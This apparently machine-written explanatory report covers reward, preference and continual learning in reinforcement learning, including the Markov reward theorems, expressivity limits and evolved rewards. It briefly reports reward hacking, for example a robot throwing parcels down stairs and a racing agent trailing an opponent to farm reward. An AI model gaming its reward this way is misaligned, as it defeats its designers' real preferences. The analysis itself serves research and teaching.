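# Where reward and preference come from in learning systems, and how continual, open-ended learning could work

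## What reward, preference and continual learning mean

In machine learning, programs acquire abilities from data or experience instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out, as older software did. Almost all machine learning starts from a measure of success. An email filter improves by making fewer mistakes on messages that people have sorted, and a chess program improves by winning more games. Somebody chooses the measure beforehand, and somebody usually stops the learning once the results look good enough. Some researchers now question both practices. They ask where the measure comes from, whether a system needs one from outside, and what happens if a system keeps learning long after it has finished the task its designers built it for.

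### Learning from errors and learning from rewards

Most of the systems in this report are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that improves a score. Very often the score is a loss, which measures the model's error on data, so training reduces it. For example, a network can learn to predict the next word of a text, with the text itself supplying the right answer. If the network gives the correct word a probability of 1/4, a standard loss, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.39. If a change to the weights raises the probability to 1/2, the loss drops to about 0.69.

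Reinforcement learning deals with cases where nobody can supply the right answer. The learning system, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It then observes the new situation and acts again. The agent can't tell from a low reward what it should have done, so it has to try different actions. Training strengthens its tendency to take the actions that bring more reward in total.

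A delivery robot makes a small example. Its battery is high, low or flat, and at each step it does one thing:

| Battery | Action | Reward | Battery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Deliver a parcel | +1 | Low |
| Low | Deliver a parcel | +1 | Flat |
| Low | Go to the charging dock | 0 | High |
| Flat | Wait for someone to rescue it | −3 | High |

The reward column is the robot's reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, and here the only choice is what to do when the battery is low. Docking has the lower immediate reward, 0 rather than 1. Reinforcement learning takes later rewards into account through value, the total reward an agent expects from a situation onward. It usually discounts future rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its size, where γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ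 at 0.9, a robot that always docks earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a high battery has a value of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. A robot that presses on earns 1, 1, −3 in a repeating cycle, and a high battery has a value of about −2.0. With γ at 0.1, the −3 for being rescued counts for so little that running flat becomes the best policy. The discount is therefore part of how the designer specifies what the robot should do.

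The robot does not start out knowing these values. Many methods estimate them by comparing one guess with the next. Suppose the robot's current guess is 3 for a high battery and 4 for a low one. It delivers a parcel, receives a reward of 1 and ends up with a low battery, which suggests that the high battery was worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. The difference of 1.6 is called a reward prediction error, and the method moves the old guess part of the way from 3 toward 4.6.

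A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of such a problem. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the reward function and, in most versions, the discount. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what comes next. If the battery aged, the model above would no longer be Markov, because the number of past charges would affect what comes next and the state "high" does not record that number.

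### Loss, reward and two kinds of preference

When people say what a system is "trying to do", they can mean any of four things. Loss and reward are fairly easy to tell apart. The loss for the robot's value estimates measures the size of their prediction errors. Training can reduce this loss to nearly zero even if the robot strands itself every third step, so the estimate of −2.0 can be accurate while the robot is useless.

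The designer's preference is a ranking of outcomes as better, worse or equally good, and it is distinct from the reward function. An office manager wants the parcels intact and nobody tripping over the robot, but the reward function above counts only deliveries and rescues. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses r* for a function that represents the designer's preferences and r̂ for the proxy that the agent optimises in practice. A robot that throws parcels down the stairwell to save time is reward hacking, because it scores well on r̂ and badly on r*. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), designers commonly respond by watching what the trained agent does and editing the reward by hand.

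Designers can also write more of their preferences into the reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a predicted human score, multiplied by a strength setting, to the environment's reward at every step. *IncentRL* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between an action's outcomes and the outcomes the designer prefers. It warns that the extra term can change the problem. For example, if the designer prefers the robot to be nearer the addressee after each step, the robot may never back out through the door it needs.

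The agent's own preference is the hardest of the four to pin down. Rewards shaped the delivery robot's policy, but that policy may not express the robot's own ranking of outcomes. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's page of notes on a 2016 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, records one answer, that a system has a goal when an observer finds that a useful way to understand its behaviour. On this view, behaviour is the evidence for a preference, but it is poor evidence while the agent is still learning. Someone who watched the robot only in its first week, when it ran out of charge every afternoon, might think it preferred to do so. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this problem, using the example of a film service whose customer is still finding out which films she likes.

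### Reward as a starting point

Reinforcement learning mostly takes the reward as given. The assumption behind it is the reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004. As Taha records in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, it holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where a scalar is a single number. The hypothesis is true only for goals that meet certain requirements, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify completely in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Even work on continual learning starts from this hypothesis. For example, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces its subject with the hypothesis and a Markov decision process (MDP) that lists the reward function as one of its components.

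Textbooks treat the reward as part of the environment, because a reward that the agent could rewrite would not set it a task. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook on computational agents, the agent acts in an environment, observes its state and receives rewards. "Environment" here means everything the agent cannot change at will, so it includes the battery gauge and the code that counts parcels, even though both are inside the robot's casing.

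Kory Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the convention leaves out most of the work. In *The Reward Problem* (2024), he complains that most research assumes a meaningful reward at every moment, in any environment an agent might face. He separates "the RL Problem", how to maximise a given reward efficiently, from "the Reward Problem", where the reward comes from, who designs it and why they give it that form. As evidence, he points to famous successes that relied on people designing the reward by hand. The reward for mastering the board game Go was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until then, but somebody first had to adopt a scoring rule that a computer could apply to any finished game. For the video game Dota 2, experts on the game picked several signals and weighted them; with a reward for winning and losing alone, the agent trained about ten times more slowly. Sony's racing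 agent earned reward for progress along the track and learned to stay behind a fast opponent, collecting reward without risking a crash, until its designers added a bonus for overtaking.

Mathewson concludes that rewards come from people and will continue to, and he invites counterexamples. His sample favours that claim, since people had built all of its games and simulators from scratch. Animals are the obvious exception. Hamidi and Deacon (2025) observe in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that engineers supply the reward function in artificial intelligence, while accounts of biological motivation trace it back to evolution. Mathewson allows that agents might one day evolve rewards or propose them to one another, but he expects people to keep judging whether the resulting behaviour is good. His more lasting point is that even if the reward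 hypothesis is right and a reward function exists for every goal, finding it may be intractable, and it may give rewards so rarely that the agent never receives one to learn from.

### From costs to rewards to measured preferences

The idea of reward as a single number has a long history. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts its history with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh a good or an evil together with the probability that it happens. Jeremy Bentham later argued that everything in life could be weighed, and Frank Ramsey gave the idea a quantitative form in 1931.

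Engineers approached the idea through cost functions. In control theory, a cost function might measure the energy a machine uses during a run, and it has a definite minimum that a good controller can reach or approach. The term "reward" came from psychology experiments on how animals learn from consequences. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine in which a pleasure stimulus made tentative changes permanent and a pain stimulus cancelled them. In the 1950s Richard Bellman worked out how to compute long-run value step by step (the sum 1 + 0.9 × 4 above is a small example), and later researchers combined his mathematics with trial-and-error learning. Their best results came in games and physical control, where everyone could agree on what success was.

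Researchers began using measured preferences when they wanted behaviour that nobody could write a reward for, such as giving a helpful answer. They asked people to compare outputs and trained a model to predict the comparisons. Lambert and colleagues object that the optimisation methods stayed much the same even though the target had become a different kind of thing. A cost function returns the same number for the same situation, whereas people disagree with one another, change their minds and choose differently depending on how a screen presents the options. Some economists go further and doubt that preferences are anything more than a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. None of this stops the method from working in practice, but "the optimum" no longer has the clear meaning it had for an engineer minimising energy.

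Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on several of these scores in turn. In pretraining, they adjust the weights to lower the next-word loss over a very large amount of text. They then tune the model, typically on example answers and afterwards against a reward model, a network trained on human or AI judgements to predict which output people would prefer. For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss is log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), where r is the score it gives. This loss is about 0.69 when the two answers tie and 0.13 when the chosen one leads by two points. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights so that its answers score higher. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a unit test for code. After that, they usually freeze the weights and release the model. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026),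 in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and note that most providers train on static datasets and release new models every few months; the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, whose developers update it throughout the day, is an exception.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutton argued that language models have no goal because they get no feedback in ordinary use on whether what they said was right. This fits pretraining well, but it fits a tuned model less well, since that model received rewards for its answers during tuning. Once the model is frozen, however, it no longer receives those rewards.

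### Three habits of the field

Training until the result is good and then stopping is one of three habits that Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, want their colleagues to notice. (They admit that "dogma" is harsher than they mean.)

They call another the environment spotlight. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP or a close relative, but no agreed model of an agent. A popular learning algorithm can't serve as one, because it describes only one way an agent might work and gives no general account of what an agent is. This makes the agent's own preference hard to locate, since the theory includes so little about the agent.

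An MDP has at least one optimal policy, so it is natural to search for one and stop once it is found. Once the delivery robot docks reliably, it has nothing left to learn. Abel and colleagues propose treating learning as adaptation, in which agents keep improving, but they leave open what such learning aims at and how to measure its progress. Hamidi and Deacon object that the proposal never defines adaptation. Drawing on evolution, they define it as optimisation alongside a search for novelty that has no objective. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem to the field's focus on artefacts, which are finished policies that researchers extract and then test. They argue that for an agent that keeps learning, all past experience is training and all future experience is testing.

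Keeping a policy fixed during use was often sensible. Behdin and colleagues list well-known systems that did this, including programs for backgammon and Go and a controller for stratospheric balloons. They explain that it worked because the environment didn't change or was easy to simulate, or because the deployment was short or local.

Abel and colleagues are less critical of the reward hypothesis, which they count as the remaining dogma, than of the others. A designer who writes down a reward commits to ranking every pair of outcomes on one scale, and some philosophers deny that happiness and justice can be measured on the same scale. Abel and colleagues would keep reward as one way to express goals, alongside constraints and logical conditions.

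### Learning with no last day

Continual learning is learning that goes on as new experience arrives, with no final training phase. Researchers agree on the name more than on the details. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the settings into lifelong adaptation, non-stationarity learning, task-incremental learning and task-agnostic learning. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025), an agent faces a sequence of tasks and is expected to do well on every one it has met so far. A more formal definition counts a problem as continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Behdin and colleagues point out that checkers doesn't meet this definition, because the game is solved and a perfect player gains nothing from more practice. The delivery robot's problem does meet it once the battery ages, the corridors move, and the office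 manager decides that quiet matters more than speed.

Open-ended learning keeps producing new tasks, skills or artefacts with no fixed end point. A robot that relearns its routes after every refurbishment could go on for decades and only ever deliver parcels, so it would be a continual learner but not an open-ended one. An open-ended robot would start stacking the parcels, then opening doors, then setting itself problems that no one in the office had thought of. A system can also be open-ended without learning continually. For example, a program with a frozen network inside it might generate new mazes indefinitely.

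In the usual research setup, continual learning still gets its direction from outside the agent. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* gives each task its own reward function. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to what they call measurable deployment, where an evaluative signal still reaches the agent after release, such as a completed ride or an accepted code suggestion. Without that signal, their argument gives no way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Suppose the office closes and the robot keeps running. It can still recharge and its weights can still change, but its reward is for delivering parcels, which nobody sends any more. What it learns next will depend on whether someone writes it a new reward function or it can get a direction from its own experience.

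## When preferences can be written as a reward: the theorems

The office manager wants her parcels intact, her corridors safe and, lately, some quiet. The delivery robot gets one number per step. Whether such numbers can express everything she wants is partly a mathematical question, and a group of theorems answers that part. Each theorem starts from somebody's preferences, sets conditions on them, and works out what sort of reward would rank things the same way. (The claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence is a separate one.)

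### Four axioms and a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid the groundwork in their 1940s book on the theory of games. They made four assumptions about preferences between lotteries, which give each outcome with a known probability. Suppose the manager is expecting a parcel that may arrive today, arrive tomorrow or get lost.

Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, she prefers one or is equally happy with either. Transitivity means that if she prefers getting the parcel today to getting it tomorrow, and tomorrow to never, she also prefers today to never. Continuity means that, since tomorrow lies between the other two outcomes, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to her as getting the parcel tomorrow for certain. The gamble delivers the parcel today with some probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p.

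Bowling and colleagues explain independence with an example. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana has to choose between two coins with the same weighting. One coin wins her an apple on heads, the other wins her a banana on heads, and both win her chocolate on tails. Independence means that she picks the apple coin, whatever the weighting. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend this by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, her choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she wants the apple.

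Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if we can assign each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can calculate these utilities from the break-even points. If "today" has a utility of 1, "lost" has a utility of 0, and the manager's break-even point is at p = 0.9, then "tomorrow" has a utility of 0.9. We could have used 50 and −50 instead of 1 and 0, so a utility is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same scale.

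### The fifth axiom

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a whole history of observations and actions, so the four axioms give a utility to each complete history rather than a reward at each step. Bowling and colleagues mention a simple way to get a reward at each step, which is to use the change in the utility of the history so far. These rewards always add up to the total change in utility, but calculating them may require remembering the whole history. A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action, a pair that Bowling and colleagues call a transition.

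Their fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. Write t·A for "transition t, followed by A". In terms of utilities, the axiom is

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting a transition t in front of two prospects, A and B, multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor can vary with the transition but can't depend on A or B. An axiom about preferences should not mention utilities, so Bowling and colleagues restate the equation as a requirement that a person be indifferent between two gambles. One gives t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)) and otherwise B; the other gives t·B with that probability and otherwise A. When γ(t) is 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss, and the axiom means that she doesn't mind which of two histories t comes before, even if she much prefers one of them.

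The Markov reward theorem then holds that preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h, and the expected value of u ranks the lotteries as the person does. The proof is short. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The gap equation becomes u(t·A) − r(t) = γ(t)u(A), which is the recursion. In the other direction, r(t) cancels when one subtracts u(t·B) from u(t·A), and the gap equation comes back.

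For example, let a be delivering a letter, with a reward of 1, and b delivering a parcel, with a reward of 3, and let γ be 0.5 for both. "a then b" is worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and "b then a" is worth 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. We can check the axiom by putting a letter in front of each delivery. A parcel alone is worth 2 more than a letter alone. "Letter, parcel" is worth 2.5 and "letter, letter" is worth 1.5, so the gap has halved, as the axiom requires. The two gambles also have the same expected utility. The first gives "letter, parcel" with probability 2/3 and a letter alone with probability 1/3, so its expected utility is 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 1 = 2. The second gives "letter, letter" with probability 2/3 and a parcel alone with probability 1/3, so its expected utility is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 3 = 2.

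### Exactly one coffee

Suppose someone wants exactly one coffee, so one cup is worth 1 to her and none or two are worth 0. She satisfies the first four axioms, because every history has a utility and she can take expected values. But the recursion for two cups is 0 = 1 + γ × 1, so γ would have to be −1. The axiom doesn't allow that, and the gambles would be undefined because 1/(1 + γ) would be a division by zero. Another cup makes things better if she hasn't had one and worse if she has, and an allowed γ can shrink a difference in utility but can't reverse its sign.

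The repair is to put the number of cups so far into the observation. "Drink, with none so far" and "drink, with one so far" are then different transitions, and they can have different rewards, +1 and −1. With a discount of 1, no cups total 0, one cup totals 1, and two cups total 1 − 1 = 0. If a third cup makes things no worse, it gets 0. (The theorem covers every sequence one can write down, including impossible ones such as two first cups in a row. The sum gives those a value as well, but it never affects a real choice.)

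The reward can depend on a count that the agent does not observe. Bowling and colleagues prove a version of their result for a designer who holds the preferences, sees more than the agent does and sends it the reward. A barista robot could receive +1 for the first cup and −1 for the second without seeing the tally. The reward would express the customer's preference correctly, but the two situations might look the same to the robot, in which case it could not learn when to stop.

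When a task never ends, complete preferences over finite histories can still leave two policies unranked. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onward, its history so far is always at least as good. Suppose, with no discounting, that one policy earns 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on, while another earns 1 and then nothing. The first policy's running total alternates between 2 and 0 while the second's stays at 1, so the lead changes at every step and neither policy counts as at least as good as the other.

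### Tasks that fit no Markov reward

In an earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues started from the behaviour a designer wants. The designer knows which policies she would accept from a learning agent and looks for a reward that scores those policies above all others. Abel and colleagues proved that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward does this. They also proved that no Markov reward can express some rankings of policies or some rankings of sequences of states and actions.

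For example, suppose an environment has two states, left and right, which alternate whatever the agent does. In each state the agent presses a red or a blue button. Alice requires the agent to press the same colour in both states, so she accepts "always red" and "always blue" and rejects the two policies that use a different colour in each state.

Starting on the left, the agent is there at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. A reward of x for its button on the left therefore contributes x/(1 − γ²) to the policy's value, and a reward of y on the right contributes γy/(1 − γ²). Call the contributions L(red), L(blue), R(red) and R(blue). The values of the four policies are:

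| | Red on the right | Blue on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Red on the left | L(red) + R(red) | L(red) + R(blue) |
| Blue on the left | L(blue) + R(red) | L(blue) + R(blue) |

The scores of the two acceptable policies add up to L(red) + L(blue) + R(red) + R(blue), and so do the scores of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy scored higher than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger total. The totals are equal, so no such reward exists, whatever the discount. The example in the paper requires a different button on each side, and the same sum shows that no reward works there either. The same problem arises for a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, no matter which.

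*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact rule for when a reward can make the acceptable policies precisely the optimal ones. Such a reward exists if and only if Alice can list the permitted actions for each state separately and accepts every policy that follows the lists. "Same button on both sides" fails because the right-hand list depends on what the agent did on the left. A Markov reward also can't make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be optimal too.

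These failures also occur outside puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can find a suitable reward, or establish that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the designer has to know the environment in advance, because some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments and no single reward that works in all of them.

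Bowling and colleagues trace the button problem to their fifth axiom. Pressing red on the right is better than pressing blue if the left press was red, and worse if it was blue, so no single pair of rewards for the right-hand buttons can be correct in both cases. This is the same problem as in the coffee example, and the same fix works. If the observation includes the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for repeating its colour is enough.

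### What the other theorems assume

Two earlier sets of axioms lead to similar recursions, but their discount can exceed 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a single axiom, memorylessness, under which what happened on the way to a state doesn't change the ranking of what could come next. From this they get a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. If the robot moves to the hospital wing and every later delivery matters twice as much, the move has a multiplier of 2. Bowling and colleagues show that memorylessness amounts to the fifth axiom without its upper limit on γ, at least when γ is above zero. A stronger axiom, additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom covers cases where only the first and last states matter, as in chess but not gymnastics. The utility is then a number assigned to the final state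 minus a number assigned to the first.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that finished histories are the right things to rank. Suppose the robot sets off down a long corridor with a nearly flat battery and happens to make it. It's unclear whether to judge that history by what happened or by what could have happened. Pitis therefore ranks prospects. A prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from there, considered before any chance events have happened. Besides four von Neumann-Morgenstern-style axioms, he assumes that actions the agent will never get to take are irrelevant, that a plan ranks the same before and after the step leading to it, and that the very distant future matters less and less. He also assumes that the past doesn't affect the ranking.

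| Source | What the preferences rank | Added to the four axioms | Utility from a step onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | A state with a policy | Three axioms, and independence of the past | Reward + multiplier × expected later utility; the multiplier can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries of finite sequences of states and actions | Memorylessness | Reward + multiplier × later utility; the multiplier can exceed 1 |
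| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | The same | Additivity | Reward + later utility |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries of finite histories of observations and actions | Temporal γ-indifference | Reward + γ × later utility; γ from 0 to 1 |

Pitis illustrates a problem with the usual fixed discount using a walker who travels forever along a cliff with three parallel paths and can jump down but not climb back up. Staying on the low path is worth 100, staying on the high path 50 and staying on the middle one 0, and Pitis also assigns values to several routes that jump down along the way. With a discount of 0.9, the only rewards that fit the best routes make staying high worth −30 and staying in the middle worth −20, which reverses their order, and no other fixed discount below 1 works either.

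This matters less if the agent finds the best policy. Pitis proves that for any fixed discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the best policy its true utility at every state. That function is R(s,a) = U*(s,a) − γE[U*(s′)], where U* is the utility of acting optimally afterwards and s′ is the next state. Under this reward, only suboptimal policies can be ranked in the wrong order. But a learning agent spends most of its time comparing suboptimal policies, and in a complicated enough world it may never find the best one.

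### Incomparable values

The theorems are useful only to the extent that people's preferences satisfy the axioms. Completeness is easy to doubt. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy, which may not be comparable. A small improvement to one option can distinguish incomparability from indifference. If a judge were indifferent between a just sentence and a merciful one, a slight improvement to the just sentence would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she finds the two incomparable.

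One reply is to drop the axiom, as the game theorist Robert Aumann did in his 1962 utility theory for incomplete preferences. Abel and colleagues also let Alice leave some policies unranked. A reward can then match every comparison she does make. But it gives every policy a numerical value, so it also ranks the pairs she left unranked. Different rewards can rank those pairs differently, so choosing one means making a judgement that Alice declined to make.

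### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais put the best-known case against independence in 1953. In a common version, people choose between A and B and then between C and D:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose the certain million in A over B, and then choose D over C. No utility function u fits both choices. A and B share an 89% chance of a million, and C and D share an 89% chance of nothing. Without the shared part, each choice is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million with a 1% chance of nothing. Preferring A to B means that 0.11u($1m) is greater than 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and preferring D to C means that it is smaller.

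Bowling and colleagues discuss human irrationality in general and reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. People often choose badly by their own standards. That reply covers mistakes, but not someone who understands the algebra and still wants A because she would bitterly regret ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. Her preferences satisfy independence again if we count "nothing, after turning down a million" as a worse outcome than plain "nothing". But if any violation justifies a finer description, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

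Designers can have Allais-like preferences on purpose, for instance when they dislike risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add 0 or 1. The designer scores a policy by its average total minus a penalty, which we can set at three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the random draw always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the draw. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth axiom and repair it by adding the draw to the state. That recovers the best behaviour, but the designer's full ranking still breaks independence. She prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, yet a fair coin toss between 1 and 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than getting 0 whichever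 way the coin lands.

### Several rewards at once

When a single reward can't express a preference, designers can use several. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, sets a minimum total for each reward that an acceptable policy must reach. This solves the version of the button task that requires a different colour on each side. Pressing red gives rewards of (0, 0), pressing blue gives (1, −1), the discount factor is 0.9, and the minimum totals are 2 and −8. A policy that presses blue on only one side totals about 5 on the first reward and about −5 on the second, which meets both minimums. Never pressing blue totals 0 on the first reward, and always pressing it totals −10 on the second, so each of these policies misses a minimum.

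We can see why by placing the four policies at the corners of a square, with the left-hand choice along one axis and the right-hand choice along the other. Requiring a minimum total for a single reward divides the square with one straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. Two rewards give two lines, and the strip between them can contain just one of the pairs. Miura proves that enough rewards can mark out any set of deterministic policies, as long as no acceptable policy leads to exactly the same pattern of states and actions as an unacceptable one.

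The extra power comes from giving up an axiom. Suppose the manager wants as many parcels as possible while average noise stays at or below 1. A slow round delivers 1 parcel with a noise of 1, a fast round delivers 3 with a noise of 2, and a parked robot delivers nothing and makes no noise. She prefers slow to fast, because fast exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot does its round or stays parked. Slow-or-parked averages 0.5 parcels, while fast-or-parked averages 1.5 parcels with a noise of exactly 1, so she prefers fast-or-parked. Mixing both rounds with the same alternative has reversed her preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues work through a similar example. An absolute priority violates continuity instead, because if no number of parcels could make up for the slightest extra chance of an injury, there is no break-even point.

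The manager's preferences are reasonable in both cases. A limit on an average is an ordinary thing to want, so the theorem's conditions exclude some sensible goals. Whether animals run on a single reward is a separate question that depends on evolution rather than axioms.

The most general way to handle goals that depend on the past is still to add the missing information to the agent's observations. This is easy when that information is a cup count or the colour of the last button, but not always. Abel and colleagues point out that rewards that depend on the whole past are a poor target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length. Pitis gives a general method that merges two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of future policies. Even with finitely many original states, this method can produce uncountably many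 new ones. An agent that never stops learning keeps adding to its history, so someone has to decide what it may forget.

### Reward as notation

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026), David Abel and Mark Ho proposed a way to think about all these results, using the distinction in linguistics between the form of an expression and its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards combine into values, values rank policies, and a reward function's meaning is the ranking it produces. Two reward functions that look quite different can therefore mean the same thing, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

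Suppose a runner wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. If slower days carry no penalty, she can collect the most reward by slowing down and speeding up again forever. If each slower day carries a penalty equal to the reward for the matching improvement, slowing down and speeding up again gives no net reward, and her original goal is unchanged. Shaping rewards of this second kind, which are based on the change in some measure of the runner's state, don't alter which behaviour is best.

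The expressivity theorems then describe which goals a notation can express. Abel and Ho restate the 2021 result a little too strongly, as if every finite environment had a task that no reward can express. An environment with a single state is a counterexample, because a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the others always works. Markov reward is less expressive than several alternatives, including average reward, constraints and temporal logic, but it suits dynamic programming, Bellman's step-by-step method. That is a good practical reason for its popularity, but it doesn't show whether people's goals have that form.

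Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with the reward or with the preference. The theorems all begin with the preference. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from someone's ranking alone. The ranking covers how each transition, once and twice in a row, compares with the best and worst cases. If one letter is worth 1 and two are worth 1.5, the discount is 1.5/1 − 1 = 0.5. The coffee drinker's values of 1 and 0 give −1, which is impossible for a discount. Developers who fit a reward to human comparisons also start from answers that people have already given.

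We can't get the missing ranking by watching behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any policy that picks one definite action in each state is optimal for a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. Such a reward exists even for the robot that strands itself every third step, so its existence doesn't show what the robot, or anyone else, prefers. In the closed office, we could use the theorems to turn a new ranking of outcomes into a new reward function, but the ranking would have to come from somewhere else.

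## Where animals' rewards come from: simulated evolution and brain studies

A rat prefers sugar water to plain water and will learn to press a lever for it. No designer gave it this preference, and the usual explanation is evolution. Animals whose tastes helped them survive and breed left more descendants, who inherited the tastes. This is plausible, but it leaves open why animals have tastes for sugar and warmth when natural selection favors only leaving more descendants, and whether an animal's many wants amount to a single reward. The evidence comes from simulations and recordings of brain cells, along with some economic theory.

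### Fitness selects the reward

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) makes the evolutionary explanation precise by separating fitness from reward. Fitness is used only to select agents, and reward is the only one of the two that an agent learns from during its life.

Their definition starts with a particular learning agent, a set of environments it might be born into and a list of candidate reward functions. To test a candidate, one draws an environment at random, lets a newborn agent live and learn there with that reward, and works out the fitness of its whole life. Doing this many times gives an average, and the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

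r* = arg max over r of E[F(h)],

where h is the history of one life, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life.

F covers the agent's whole life, including the early period when it still performs badly, so a reward that speeds up learning can beat one that describes success more accurately. The optimal reward also depends on the learner, and an agent that learns faster or forgets more might need a different one. The optimal reward can't do worse than one that simply rewards fitness, because that reward is among the candidates. Experiments are needed to show whether it does better.

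### A thirsty agent

In the first experiment, the agent lives on a 6×6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps to walk through. Food is always available in one corner and water in another. Each life lasts 75,000 steps, and the corners change only between lives. Eating leaves the agent fed for one step, and each fed step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

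Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. For each one they used the learning and exploration rates that suited it best, so that no candidate lost because of poor settings. This was the best reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on fitness alone has one number for "fed" and another for "hungry", and ignores thirst. Many candidates beat the best reward of this kind, and every one of them had a thirst penalty, meaning that it made being hungry and thirsty worse than being merely hungry. In the table the penalty is −0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04, which is also where performance peaked. (It looks odd that being fed and thirsty pays more than being fed and not thirsty, but agents were fed so rarely that Singh and colleagues left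 those states out of their analysis.)

The penalty helps because it makes the agent's reward 0.04 higher as soon as it drinks. If the reward ignores thirst, an agent that has just reached the water gets no more reward on the next step for drinking than for wandering off. Drinking then leads to reward only if the agent crosses the grid and eats before it gets thirsty again. This has to happen by luck, probably several times, before a chain of prediction errors passes credit for the meal back to the drink.

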